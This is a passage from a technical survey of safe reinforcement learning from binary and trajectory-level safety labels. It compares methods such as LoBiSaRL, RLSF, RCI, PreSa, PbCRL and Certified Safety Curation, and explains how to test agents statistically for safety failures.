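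SABRE is the strongest option for a machine that can stop safely and whose labeller is reliable, because it guarantees that the machine takes no unsafe actions. If the labels are noisy, that guarantee fails, and a statistical model such as LoBiSaRL's is more suitable, though its guarantee is weaker. SPO-LF needs less caution than LoBiSaRL, but only where actions have predictable results.

Barrier learning is suited mainly to simulators. A barrier learned in simulation could later filter a real robot's actions, but it would protect the robot only from dangers that the simulator reproduces.

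SOOPER is another option if the designers can measure costs as numbers and only need to limit the expected total. The table lists each method's requirements and its guarantees while the agent is learning.

| Method | Knowledge or help needed at the start | Safety feedback | Transitions | Safety during learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoBiSaRL | Conservative policy, limits on movement, starting score, smooth features | Random binary labels | Unknown, random | A limited chance of any unsafe action per episode, with the corrections described earlier |
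| SABRE | Safe policy, class containing the true safety function | Error-free binary labels between episodes | Unknown, random | No unsafe actions |
| SPO-LF | Safe initial states, enough initial data | Noisy numbers; binary labels also possible | Known, deterministic | No unsafe states, with high probability |
| Linear MDP method of Amani and colleagues | Safe policy, known features | Numbers | Linear in the features, random | No unsafe actions, with high probability |
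| MASE | Emergency stop | Numbers | No complete model required | No unsafe actions, with high probability |
| SOOPER | Cautious policy, prior knowledge of the dynamics | Numerical costs | Learned, random | A limit on expected discounted cost |
| Barrier learning by Castellano and colleagues | Ability to try any state-action pair | Binary damage signal without false alarms | Unknown, random | Damage occurs, but expected exposure is finite |

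## Labels for whole trajectories and neural-network agents

A reviewer who watches a whole episode may only be able to say that something in it was unsafe. Several methods from 2024 to 2026 train neural networks to judge safety from such labels, which cover a whole trajectory or a segment of it. The agent must then infer which step was at fault, and these methods usually lack the per-step confidence bounds that LoBiSaRL and SPO-LF rely on.

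### Which step was at fault?

Suppose the labels are correct and a segment is safe only if every step in it is safe. A "safe" label then means that every step was safe, while an "unsafe" label means only that at least one step was unsafe. For a 30-step segment labeled "unsafe", there are 2³⁰ − 1 (about a billion) possible combinations of safe and unsafe steps.

Comparing labelled segments can narrow down which part of a segment was unsafe. If a cleaning robot crosses a hall, drives over a cord and turns left, and the segment is labelled "unsafe", any of the three could be the cause. A second segment with the same hall and turn but no cord, labelled "safe", leaves only the cord. But if every recorded route over the cord also includes the turn, no number of labels from those routes can show which of the two is unsafe.

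A label for a long segment still carries more information than a label for a single step. If each step is independently unsafe with probability 0.001, a 100-step segment is unsafe with probability 9.5%, and its label carries about 0.45 bits, compared with 0.011 bits for a single step. One segment label therefore carries about as much information as 40 step labels, but less than half as much as separate labels for all 100 steps.

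Harm may also occur long after the mistake that causes it, as in the braking example. A method can assign the cost to the crash and let the agent learn to avoid it, or try to assign the cost to the failure to brake.

LoBiSaRL's confidence bound requires fixed features, but a neural network changes its features as it learns, so the theorems behind the bound do not apply. The methods below give no lower bound on the safety of an individual action.

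### Giving every step the segment's label

Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), the method of Chirra and colleagues, gives each state the label of its segment and trains a network to classify states. Many of these labels are wrong because harmless states in an unsafe segment are also labeled unsafe. With enough data, the network's output for a state approaches the share of its appearances that were in safe segments. The agent assigns the state a cost of 0 if that share is above half and 1 otherwise.

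An unsafe state never appears in a segment that is correctly labelled safe, so it gets a cost of 1. A harmless state can get the same cost if it often appears in the same segments as unsafe states. For example, if 60% of the segments that pass through a doorway end in a collision further on, the agent treats the doorway as unsafe. Shorter segments reduce this problem but require more labels.

RLSF collects labels while the agent is learning. It shows the reviewer only trajectories that are new to the agent, and stops collecting labels when the agent no longer produces new ones. This avoids labeling hundreds of nearly identical episodes. However, familiar states can still be uncertain. The doorway, for example, may have conflicting labels, but a rule based on novelty won't collect more labels for it once it is familiar.

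Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on simulated robots and driving. The agent can act unsafely throughout training because it has no safety filter and starts without a cost function. Its constraint limits the average total inferred cost per episode.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) measured how cautious RLSF becomes. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 20, RLSF's agent had an average cost of 8.2 and a return of 5.8, while an agent trained on the true costs had a cost of 20.7 and a return of 23.5. In a task where the robot has to press buttons, RLSF had a cost of 4.3 against a limit of 40 and ended with a negative return. The paper proposes a competing method, but one would expect excessive caution if harmless states are assigned a cost because they appear alongside unsafe ones.

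### Turning stop signals into costs

When a person or monitor halts a robot at the first unsafe step, the record shows when the episode went wrong but not why. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) learn from such records in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*. Their setting is offline, so the agent has a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot act or request more labels during training.

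Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI) first trains a network to forecast whether an episode will end in a stop. Let C be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and let Ĉ_t be the forecast after step t. The cost of a step is the change in the forecast:

c̃_t = Ĉ_t − Ĉ_{t−1}

The forecast before the first step counts as 0, and the last step's cost also includes the remaining error, C − Ĉ_T. Suppose the forecast is 0.1 while the car approaches the wall and jumps to 0.9 when the car passes the 77 m mark without braking. If the car then crashes, the approach gets a cost of 0.1, the failure to brake 0.8 and the crash 0.1. If the car had braked and the forecast had fallen from 0.1 to 0, braking would have had a cost of −0.1.

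The costs always add up to C, however poor the forecasts are. Gelo and colleagues conclude that the redistribution changes neither which policies satisfy the safety limit nor which policy is best. The equivalence they prove holds only without discounting, but their training algorithm discounts later steps. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 counts as 0.61 at step 50 and as 0.82 if RCI moves it to step 20.

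The printed training objective also scores only the forecast for the complete trajectory. A network that raised its forecast only at the crash would meet this objective and assign the whole cost to the last step. In the highway experiment, however, the learned costs rise gradually as the car approaches other vehicles.

Unlike most limits on average cost, RCI's is exactly a limit on the chance of a violation when costs are not discounted. This is because an episode's total cost is 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise. A limit of 0.05 is then the long-term constraint with δ = 5%. However, the theory does not show that the trained policy meets the limit, because the algorithm has to estimate the policy's cost from recordings of other policies.

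Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a hazardous sphere. They generated 5,000 episodes for each task. In the main highway test, half of the episodes came from a policy trained to drive fast without regard to safety and half from random actions. RCI reduced violations roughly fivefold across the two tasks and did better than training on the raw stop signals or on a classifier's estimate of danger.

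These violation rates may be optimistic because the researchers trained policies under five different safety limits and reported results only for the limit with the fewest violations. A designer could identify that limit only by running the policies. The researchers also found no statistically significant loss of reward on the highway (p = 0.35), but with only five training runs, a real loss could easily go undetected.

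RCI tolerated some labeling errors. Gelo and colleagues shifted the stop signals by up to 15 steps and, in a separate test, reversed the safety labels of 20% of trajectories. Violations rose less with RCI than with the other two methods that used safety labels. The researchers warn that the forecasts capture correlation, not causation. If drivers in the recordings usually switch on the wipers before skidding, the forecasts could wrongly attribute skids partly to the wipers.

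### Learning a policy without a cost function

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) presents PreSa, which also learns offline. People say which of two recorded segments does the task better, and label each segment safe or unsafe. PreSa learns from both kinds of judgement without trying to find the step that made a segment unsafe.

PreSa treats the policy itself as a safety classifier. In the longer version of the paper, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) score a segment σ by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy π than under a reference policy π_ref:

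u(σ) = β Σ_t γ^t log[ π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ] − z_ref

Here β is a scale factor and z_ref is the average score of the segments in the data. The logistic function turns u into the probability that the segment is safe. For example, take β = 0.1, no discounting and z_ref = 0. If the new policy makes each of ten actions twice as likely, the score is 0.1 × 10 × log 2 ≈ 0.69 and the probability is 67%.

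PreSa trains the policy to agree with people's preferences while keeping the average probability of classifying segments correctly at or above a minimum. This makes actions from safe segments more likely and actions from unsafe ones less likely. It also discourages harmless actions in unsafe segments unless safe segments contain them too, so PreSa has the same problem with association as RLSF.

The constraint applies only to the recorded segments, so a policy can classify all of them correctly and still reach a state that none of them contains. The evidence for safety is therefore experimental. Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on simulated robots and driving, and report that it produced safe agents at least as often as offline methods that had the true rewards and costs. Most of the feedback came from a program, but one driving experiment used human feedback. In that experiment, PreSa produced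 a higher proportion of safe behaviour than a method that used preferences alone.

### Why comparisons still need binary labels

Li, Ruan and Geng use comparisons for safety instead of reward. In their method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), reviewers say which of two trajectories is safer. The usual Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of choosing τ₁ depends on the difference in total cost:

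Pr(τ₁ is safer than τ₂) = μ( Ĉ(τ₂) − Ĉ(τ₁) )

where μ is the logistic function. Adding 100 to every trajectory's cost would change none of these probabilities, so comparisons alone cannot show where "safe" ends. PbCRL therefore also uses a binary label for each trajectory and sets the boundary at zero: the probability that τ is safe is μ(−Ĉ(τ)).

Even a model that orders and classifies every trajectory correctly can get the average cost wrong. Suppose the cost limit is 20, nine episodes cost 10 each and one costs 150. The average is 24, which is above the limit. A model that gives the nine safe episodes a cost of −1 and the unsafe one a cost of 3 has classified all ten correctly, but its average is −0.6, so the agent appears to meet the limit. Li and colleagues argue that this happens often, because one collision tends to lead to others, which makes a few episodes very costly.

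To fix this, they replace Ĉ(τ) with Ĉ(τ) − δ in the formula for unsafe trajectories. Here δ is a margin they call a dead zone, not the failure probability. To fit the labels, the model must now give unsafe trajectories values of Ĉ(τ) further above zero. If the value for the costly episode in the example rises from 3 to 10, the average rises to 0.1 and the agent detects that it is over the limit.

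| Task and cost limit | Trained on true costs | PbCRL | Standard Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal (20) | cost 20.7, return 23.5 | cost 18.5, return 23.4 | cost 27.0, return 24.3 |
| Push an object (35) | cost 36.2, return 4.8 | cost 34.9, return 3.2 | cost 41.9, return 4.1 |
| Press buttons (40) | cost 38.3, return 9.0 | cost 37.5, return 8.7 | cost 50.8, return 9.0 |

PbCRL stayed within the limit on all three tasks, while the standard model exceeded it by 20% to 35%. A margin of 1 worked better than 0.1 or 2, but the right margin depends on the task, and the labels don't indicate how high the costs of unsafe episodes are. PbCRL adjusts the margin during training until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the observed share. This doesn't ensure that the average cost is right, because two sets of episodes can have the same share of unsafe ones but very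 different average costs.

PbCRL's agent can also act unsafely during training. Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy for the inferred constraint, but this constraint limits only the average cost. They assume that reviewers make no errors.

PbCRL can also train a language model on safety comparisons and binary safety labels. In a small experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, PbCRL had a win rate of 82.1% for harmlessness, as scored by an automatic judge, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, an earlier method that also learns a cost model.

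### A guarantee about the training data

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) describes a method that scores whole recorded trajectories, keeps the safest and trains a policy to imitate them. Its statistical guarantee covers the data, not the policy. A trajectory counts as unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget (20 or 25 in the main experiments), so a "safe" trajectory may still contain unsafe steps.

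The scores come from 1,000 comparisons between segments of 30 steps. A network assigns each state a value, and the segment with the higher sum should be the safer one. The comparisons constrain only these sums, so the value of a single state may be quite inaccurate. A trajectory's score is its average value over hundreds of states, so these errors largely cancel.

A labeller then judges whether each of 200 trajectories, drawn at random from the whole dataset, is over budget. The method starts with the 15% of trajectories that have the highest scores, which will include about 30 of the 200. It calculates the probability of finding so few unsafe trajectories among the labelled ones in this group if more than 25% of the group were unsafe. The group passes if this probability is at most 10%. With 30 labelled trajectories from a large dataset, that means at most four can be unsafe. If the first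 group passes, the method tests larger ones and keeps the last group that passes before the first failure. If the first group fails, the method issues no certificate.

The guarantee is

Pr{ the method certifies a group and more than a share α of it is unsafe } ≤ δ

with α = 25% and δ = 10%. Haroon and Fleming call it distribution-free because it requires no model of safety, unlike LoBiSaRL's bound. It needs only a random sample and correct labels. Bad scores lead to more refusals, not to more false certificates. When the researchers reversed up to 30% of the comparisons, the rate of false certificates still never exceeded 10%. Errors in the 200 labels are more serious. If the labeller overlooks 20% of unsafe trajectories at random, a certified share of 25% can mean a true share of 31%.

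As with LoBiSaRL's Δ, the failure rate among agents or datasets that pass can be higher than the nominal rate. On PointGoal1, a navigation task, 65% of random samples led to a certificate, and about 7% of those certificates were false. On Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, only 0.4% of samples led to one, and all of those were false. A certificate is therefore much more trustworthy for a dataset whose samples usually pass.

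A limit of 25% unsafe trajectories is loose, and tightening it takes more labels. To certify a limit of 5%, the method would need about 45 labelled trajectories in the first group, all of them safe. That group contains only 15% of the data, so the method would need about 300 labels in total. With 200 labels, Haroon and Fleming could not certify 5% on any task.

### From safe data to a safe policy

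At the 25% limit, the method issued certificates on four of 15 simulated robot tasks and used a smaller, uncertified selection on the others. The resulting policies kept their average cost within budget on 12 tasks, including uncertified ones. Imitating every trajectory that was truly within budget also succeeded on 12 tasks, but requires a label for each trajectory. Three established methods that used a numerical cost for every step succeeded on five, four and two tasks.

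Good data did not always produce a safe policy. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. On a drone task from a second set of five, the cost fell to zero but the reward fell from 383 to 42. The certificate does not detect either the excess cost on Swimmer or the loss of reward on the drone task.

Haroon and Fleming therefore also ran the finished policies. They conclude with 90% confidence that, across the 15 tasks, an episode exceeds its budget at most 22% of the time, compared with 63% for a policy that imitates all the data. A designer can get this second kind of evidence only by running the policy.

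Whole trajectories matter because safe behaviour often consists of several steps that belong together. Suppose 20% of the data comes from an expert who always acts safely, and the rest from drivers who act safely at 70% of steps. A policy that imitates the average action has a 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% chance of acting safely at each step, so it completes ten steps safely only 6% of the time. A policy that imitates only the trajectories that were safe throughout is always safe.

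The experimental results are consistent with this. Imitating only truly safe segments kept the cost within budget on two of the 15 tasks. Giving more weight to individual steps with low true costs failed on HalfCheetah, a running task, where the average cost was 235 against a budget of 20, but stronger weighting succeeded on PointGoal1. These results suggest that imitating isolated steps is risky. They do not refute RCI, which uses its costs to train an agent that considers later consequences.

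### What each method limits

None of these methods guarantees that every action is safe. Offline training adds no unsafe actions, but the recordings it uses usually contain some, so collecting them involved risk.

| Method | Safety feedback | Unsafe actions during training | What the constraint or guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLSF | Segment labels, collected during training | Possible | Average inferred cost |
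| RCI | Stop signals in recordings | Only in the recordings | Average cost, with no bound for the trained policy |
| PreSa | Binary labels for recorded segments | Only in the recordings | Average classification of the recorded segments |
| PbCRL | Comparisons and trajectory labels, before and during training | Possible | Average inferred cost |
| Certified Safety Curation | Comparisons and 200 trajectory labels | Only in the recordings | Share of unsafe trajectories in the training data |

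### Binary labels against numbers

Haroon and Fleming also tested whether numerical labels would have been more useful than binary ones. They trained one network to predict whether a trajectory was over budget and another to predict its total cost. Both learned from the same 200 trajectories, without the comparisons, and selected the same share of the data for a policy to imitate.

Numerical labels brought no clear benefit over binary ones. Policies based on binary labels stayed within budget on 11 of 15 tasks, and those based on numerical labels did so on 12. With three training runs per task, a difference of one task could easily be chance. Numerical labels helped on Hopper and Swimmer but hurt on HalfCheetah. The trajectories selected using numerical labels included a larger share of unsafe ones on 11 tasks, and this share was 2.4 percentage points higher on average across all 15.

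A possible explanation is that each label covers about a thousand states, so 200 labels cover about 200,000. To test this, the researchers reduced the number of labelled states to about 2,000. The unsafe share of the selection rose only from 29% to 35%, and ten tasks remained within budget. They conclude that binary labels sufficed because a few features of the state, such as speed, distinguish safe trajectories from unsafe ones in these tasks.

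The result may not carry over to harder problems, because the labels came from the simulator's own cost function and contained no errors. The method also needs only a rough ranking of trajectories, whereas an agent that explores needs an estimate of how close it is to the safety boundary, which binary labels do not provide even when they are error-free.

When an agent learns from recordings, how the designer uses the labels may matter more than how detailed they are. Training on the 200 binary labels alone succeeded on 11 tasks, one fewer than the full method, which used 1,000 comparisons. But a label used for training cannot also be independent evidence for a certificate. Using 100 labels for training and the other 100 for the test produced certificates about as often as the full method did. A designer who can collect a few hundred binary labels may therefore not need the comparisons.

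## Testing the agent and its assumptions

LoBiSaRL's guarantee depends on assumptions that designers can check only by testing. Wachi and colleagues report one experiment, in a simulated grid world, in which the agent took no unsafe actions. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs and on whether the assumptions held.

### The grid-world experiment

Each environment is a 20 by 20 grid with randomly generated rewards and safety. The agent starts in a corner and takes 50 steps per episode. At each step it chooses up, right, down or left, and it moves that way 80% of the time unless a wall is in the way. Wachi and colleagues put the largest rewards far from the start, so an agent that stays nearby does badly. They gave the agent 10 initial labels and ran each algorithm in 100 random environments.

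The experiments compared LoBiSaRL with four other agents. One chose actions at random, and another, called "unsafe", pursued only reward. A third modelled safety with a linear function, following the method of Amani and colleagues. The fourth, called "instantaneous", checked only whether the current action was safe. The table gives rewards relative to those of the unsafe agent.

| Agent | Unsafe actions | Reward |
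|---|---|---|
| LoBiSaRL | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.76 ± 0.12 |
| Instantaneous | 3.3 ± 2.2 | 0.86 ± 0.10 |
| Linear | 18.3 ± 5.7 | 0.73 ± 0.13 |
| Random | 23.2 ± 10.3 | 0.32 ± 0.24 |
| Unsafe | 26.8 ± 13.6 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

The instantaneous agent is the most useful comparison because it tests the current action as LoBiSaRL does but lacks LoBiSaRL's new part, the margin for later steps. With the margin, unsafe actions fell from 3.3 to zero and reward fell by about 12%. If the ± figures are standard deviations across environments, which the paper does not specify, the loss of reward is about six standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

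The margin for later steps may not explain the whole difference, because LoBiSaRL also uses the bound from the first state and penalises deviations from π♯. Wachi and colleagues attribute the instantaneous agent's unsafe actions to random transitions, but an agent that starts with 10 labels may also misjudge whether its current action is safe. Giving the instantaneous agent the bound from the first state would help to separate these causes. Raising its threshold z would show whether being more cautious at each step works as well as looking ahead.

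The experiment also lacks a run of the conservative policy π♯ alone. If π♯ took no unsafe actions and earned nearly as much reward, LoBiSaRL would have added little.

### What the paper leaves out

Wachi and colleagues do not report the conservative policy they used on the grid, the smoothness constants, or how they counted unsafe actions. A tester could count either unsafe labels or actions whose true safety score is below the threshold. These counts can differ because an action with a high safety score can still receive an unsafe label.

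The result suggests the second rule. Suppose that each of the 100 runs contributes one episode, for a total of 5,000 actions. For even a 5% chance of no unsafe labels, the average probability of a safe label would have to be at least 99.94% per action, which requires a score of about 7.4. LoBiSaRL's assumptions allow such a score only with 56 or more features. The paper's example map also shows a fixed region that the agent may not visit. If the zero is a count of scores below the threshold, the experiment does not test δ, the chance of an unsafe label during an episode.

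The missing constants are a bigger problem, because with valid ones the agent could not have made its first move. (This argument is not in the paper.) The drift allows for 50 squares of movement, enough to reach any square on the grid from the start. A valid bound that permitted an action from the first state would therefore imply that π♯ is safe on the whole grid, which is impossible because the grid has a forbidden region.

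The generalised linear model, applied as specified, could not have permitted the first move either. With 10 labels, two features and Δ = 5%, its margin is at least 12 for a feature vector of length 1, but no true score exceeds 1.41. The agent must have used smaller constants, a narrower margin, an inflated estimate or an unreported rule for when the set of permitted actions is empty. The experiment therefore shows that a version of LoBiSaRL can work well, but the theorem does not explain why.

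The test was also favourable, because Wachi and colleagues generated the safety functions from the type of model that the agent assumes. Bennett and colleagues likewise tested SABRE with a safety class that suited the task. Neither experiment shows what happens when these assumptions are wrong.

### What zero failures prove

If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

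p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A single failure raises the limit by more than half:

| Runs | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

LoBiSaRL's 100 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that it fails in less than about 3% of environments of this kind. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high in practice, since a robot that completes 20 episodes a day would fail every 50 days on average.

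The runs must be independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that a shared setup or operator can make robot trials correlated. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 episodes on ten robots, and a manufacturing fault would affect every episode on a robot that has it. The sample size for that fault is ten, so the upper limit is 26%. The 5,000 actions in LoBiSaRL's experiment are not 5,000 independent tests either, because one wrong confidence bound can affect a whole run.

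Running one trained agent for thousands of episodes tests LoBiSaRL's δ only for that agent. Testing Δ, the chance that training produces a wrong bound, requires training many agents. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of trained agents act unsafely in at most 5% of their episodes, a designer would need 62 separately trained agents that each complete 59 episodes without an unsafe action, or about 3,700 episodes in total.

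Repeated attempts at a safety test also weaken the evidence that a pass provides. An agent that fails in 0.1% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without a failure. If a company tests 20 such agents and releases any that pass, it has a 64% chance of releasing at least one. The company should therefore report every attempt, including failed ones.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, describe an acceptance test, corrected for multiple testing, for agents whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect. They run 10,000 episodes for each combination of agent and noise setting. One agent never exceeded its safety budget in the noise-free setting, and they put the upper limit on its failure rate there at 0.04%. A single test at their 90% confidence level would give a limit of 0.02%, but they widen the limits to cover all of an agent's noise settings together.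 They trained only one agent per algorithm and task, so the result doesn't show how often the algorithm produces a bad agent.

A clean record also depends on how well the tester looks for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evaluating medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for adverse effects, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. If a robot's sensors miss 20% of failures, 100 clean runs support an upper limit of 3.7% on the failure rate, instead of the 3.0% they would support if the sensors caught every failure.

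### Checking the safety model

Testers can find a wrong assumption with far fewer runs than they need to prove a low failure rate. A calibration test, for example, groups held-out safety labels by the model's predicted probability of safety and compares the predictions in each group with the actual share of safe labels. The group just above the threshold for allowing an action matters most, because a small overestimate there lets the agent take actions it should reject.

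If the threshold is a score of 3, about 4.7% of labels at that score should be unsafe, or 47 in 1,000. If the tester finds 90, the model is clearly overconfident. The check is much harder at a score of 6.88, which gives a 95% chance of 50 safe actions in a row, because 1,000 labels should then include only about one unsafe label, and finding two could easily be chance. Reliably detecting that the true risk is twice the predicted one takes roughly 10,000 labels.

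Overall calibration can hide a missing feature. In the earlier example, 95% of labels were safe on a dry road and 35% on a wet one, and the model's prediction of 80% matched the average. A tester who compares the prediction with all the labels together finds no error. Fifty labels from wet roads would reveal the problem, because about 18 would be safe, while the model predicts 40. The tester therefore needs to record conditions that the agent's features leave out, such as weather, lighting and floor type.

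Labels near the threshold are scarce because a careful agent avoids actions there. Testers can get them from a simulator, from recordings, or from reviewers who judge proposed actions that nobody carries out. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a test method for robots that grasp objects, concentrates its samples near the boundary where half of the attempts succeed. A safety tester could do the same around the probability μ(z). Such a sample overrepresents difficult cases, so it gives the failure rate in normal use only if the tester reweights it.

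The confidence bound should be tested separately, since a model can be accurate on average and still have bounds that are too narrow. In a simulator with a known safety function, the tester can train 100 agents and count how many ever have a lower bound above the true score. With Δ = 5%, the expected number is at most five. Fifteen would be strong evidence that the bound's failure rate exceeds Δ.

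### Measuring how far the state moves

To check the limit on movement, the tester runs π♯ and records how far the state moves at each step, then repeats this with deliberate deviations from π♯. No step should exceed d̄ + ηx, where x is the size of the deviation. For the slow car from the earlier examples, the limit is 2 cm under π♯ and 12 cm at a deviation of 0.2.

Suppose the car sometimes moves 3 cm under π♯ because the floor slopes. With d̄ corrected to 0.03, the drift over 50 steps rises from 1.0 to 1.5, and the total deviation the agent is allowed falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The tests should therefore include slopes, slippery floors, heavy loads and a range of battery levels.

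A record with no steps above the limit puts an upper bound on how often larger movements happen, but doesn't prove that they are impossible. If the designers accept a 1% chance that at least one of 50 steps exceeds the limit, they need about 15,000 independent steps with none above it to support that figure at 95% confidence.

The smoothness constant L_φ is easier to check because the designers know the features and can calculate them for any pair of states without moving the robot. Checking the starting score takes hundreds of labels for the conservative action.

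Designers may be tempted to adjust these constants until the agent performs well. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examine the same temptation in a related field, where an algorithm searches for good settings while avoiding unsafe ones. The safety guarantee requires an upper bound on the complexity of the unknown function, and this bound is very hard to derive in practice. As far as they know, every implementation of the popular SafeOpt method and its variants used a rule of thumb instead, and so lost the guarantee. Valid bounds can be so cautious that the algorithm cannot explore at all.

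One alternative is to estimate the constant from data and allow for the chance of error. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) does this for the complexity limit, with a deliberate overestimate that is valid with high probability. LoBiSaRL could treat d̄ and η the same way, but it would need to add the chance of an underestimate to Δ.

### Introducing faults on purpose

In a simulator, testers can violate one assumption at a time, by increasing amounts, until the agent fails. They should use the simulator's true safety function to count harm, since the agent's labels may be wrong.

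Some changes to the dynamics should leave LoBiSaRL's guarantee intact. For example, a tester could make the grid-world agent go in the intended direction only 60% of the time. Reward may fall, but the agent still moves at most one square per step, so d̄ is still correct. If the agent takes unsafe actions in this test, it probably relied on something other than the stated assumptions. By contrast, a gust of wind that carries the agent two squares violates the limit on movement, so failures in that test would not be surprising.

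The tester can test for wrong features by removing a feature that affects safety and retraining the agent. To test for labelling errors, the tester can first change a random share of unsafe labels to "safe", then do the same to every unsafe label for one hazard. The second change is more dangerous because the agent never receives a label that could correct its mistake.

Some changes in dynamics can affect an agent more than others. In a navigation task, GS and colleagues found that one agent failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise and in 3.0% with strong noise in its actions. It failed in 68% when noise of the same strength was added to both its actions and its observations. Testing with action noise alone would have missed this weakness. They also varied mass, friction, the layout of the environment and the delay before an action takes effect.

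Testers should report task failures as well as safety failures, because an agent that stops early or gets stuck has fewer opportunities to cause harm and can look safer as a result. When GS and colleagues added noise to an agent's observations in a driving task, the share of episodes over the safety budget fell from 19.5% to 14.6%, but the share in which the agent failed its task rose from 0% to 70%.

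Each fault leaves different signs in the logs:

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| A missing feature | Predictions are right overall but wrong for certain conditions, and more labels do not close the gap |
| A safety score that is not linear in the features | Predictions are too high in some bands and too low in others |
| Estimates inflated by separation | The length of ŵ keeps growing or exceeds its assumed limit |
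| A limit on movement that is too low | A recorded state change exceeds d̄ + ηx |
| A starting score that is too high | π♯ gets more unsafe labels in the initial state than the score implies |
| Missed unsafe events | Audits or damage reports reveal harm in episodes labelled safe, although calibration looks good |
| Changed dynamics | State changes grow, or familiar actions start to get more unsafe labels |
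| An empty action set | The filter finds no permitted action: at the first step because the starting margin is too small, later often because the model's bound has dropped |
| Too much caution | The agent's actions and reward are almost the same as those of π♯ |

For every empty set, the log should include the step number, both lower bounds, the deviations so far and the action the agent took instead. Otherwise a tester cannot tell whether the agent stayed safe because of its safety test or by luck after the test had failed.

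### Failures during training and in use

An agent that is safe by the end of training may have caused a lot of damage along the way. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, measures this by averaging how far an agent's cost exceeds the limit over the whole of training. In a task where a humanoid robot must keep to a speed limit, all four methods tested met the cost limit at the end, but three had exceeded it during training, one of them by an average of more than the limit itself.

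This measure has the usual weakness of limits on total cost. With a limit of 25 per episode, an agent can act unsafely in every episode without exceeding it. For a long-term constraint, the relevant figure is the number of training episodes that contain any unsafe action.

Other recent measures leave out some safety violations. *CSPO* (2026) reports the share of training periods in which the average cost is over the limit, but starts counting only after 30% of training. If the average cost exceeds the limit only before then, the reported share is zero. It also measures how long an agent takes to return to the limit after exceeding it, which is useful for a robot that can survive a few violations. *CAPSULE* (2026) counts violations in ten evaluation episodes after each training update, so its figures exclude violations during the training steps.

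LoBiSaRL is meant to keep the agent safe while it learns, so testers should count safety violations from the first action of the first episode and record when they occur relative to model updates. Five unsafe episodes at the start of training suggest that the initial assumptions were wrong, whereas five after a model update suggest a problem with the new estimate.

Training results also vary from run to run. Tomilin and colleagues found that on two tasks, the results of three runs happened to be so similar that they looked more certain than the results of 20 runs. Even if ten training runs contain no unsafe actions, as many as 26% of future runs could contain at least one, at 95% confidence.

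To test the finished agent, the designers should fix its safety model and policy, then run new episodes under the conditions in which they expect to use it. If the agent later refits its safety model to new labels, it may permit actions that it rejected during the test. The designers then have to restart their count of episodes without a safety violation, because the earlier episodes came from a different agent.
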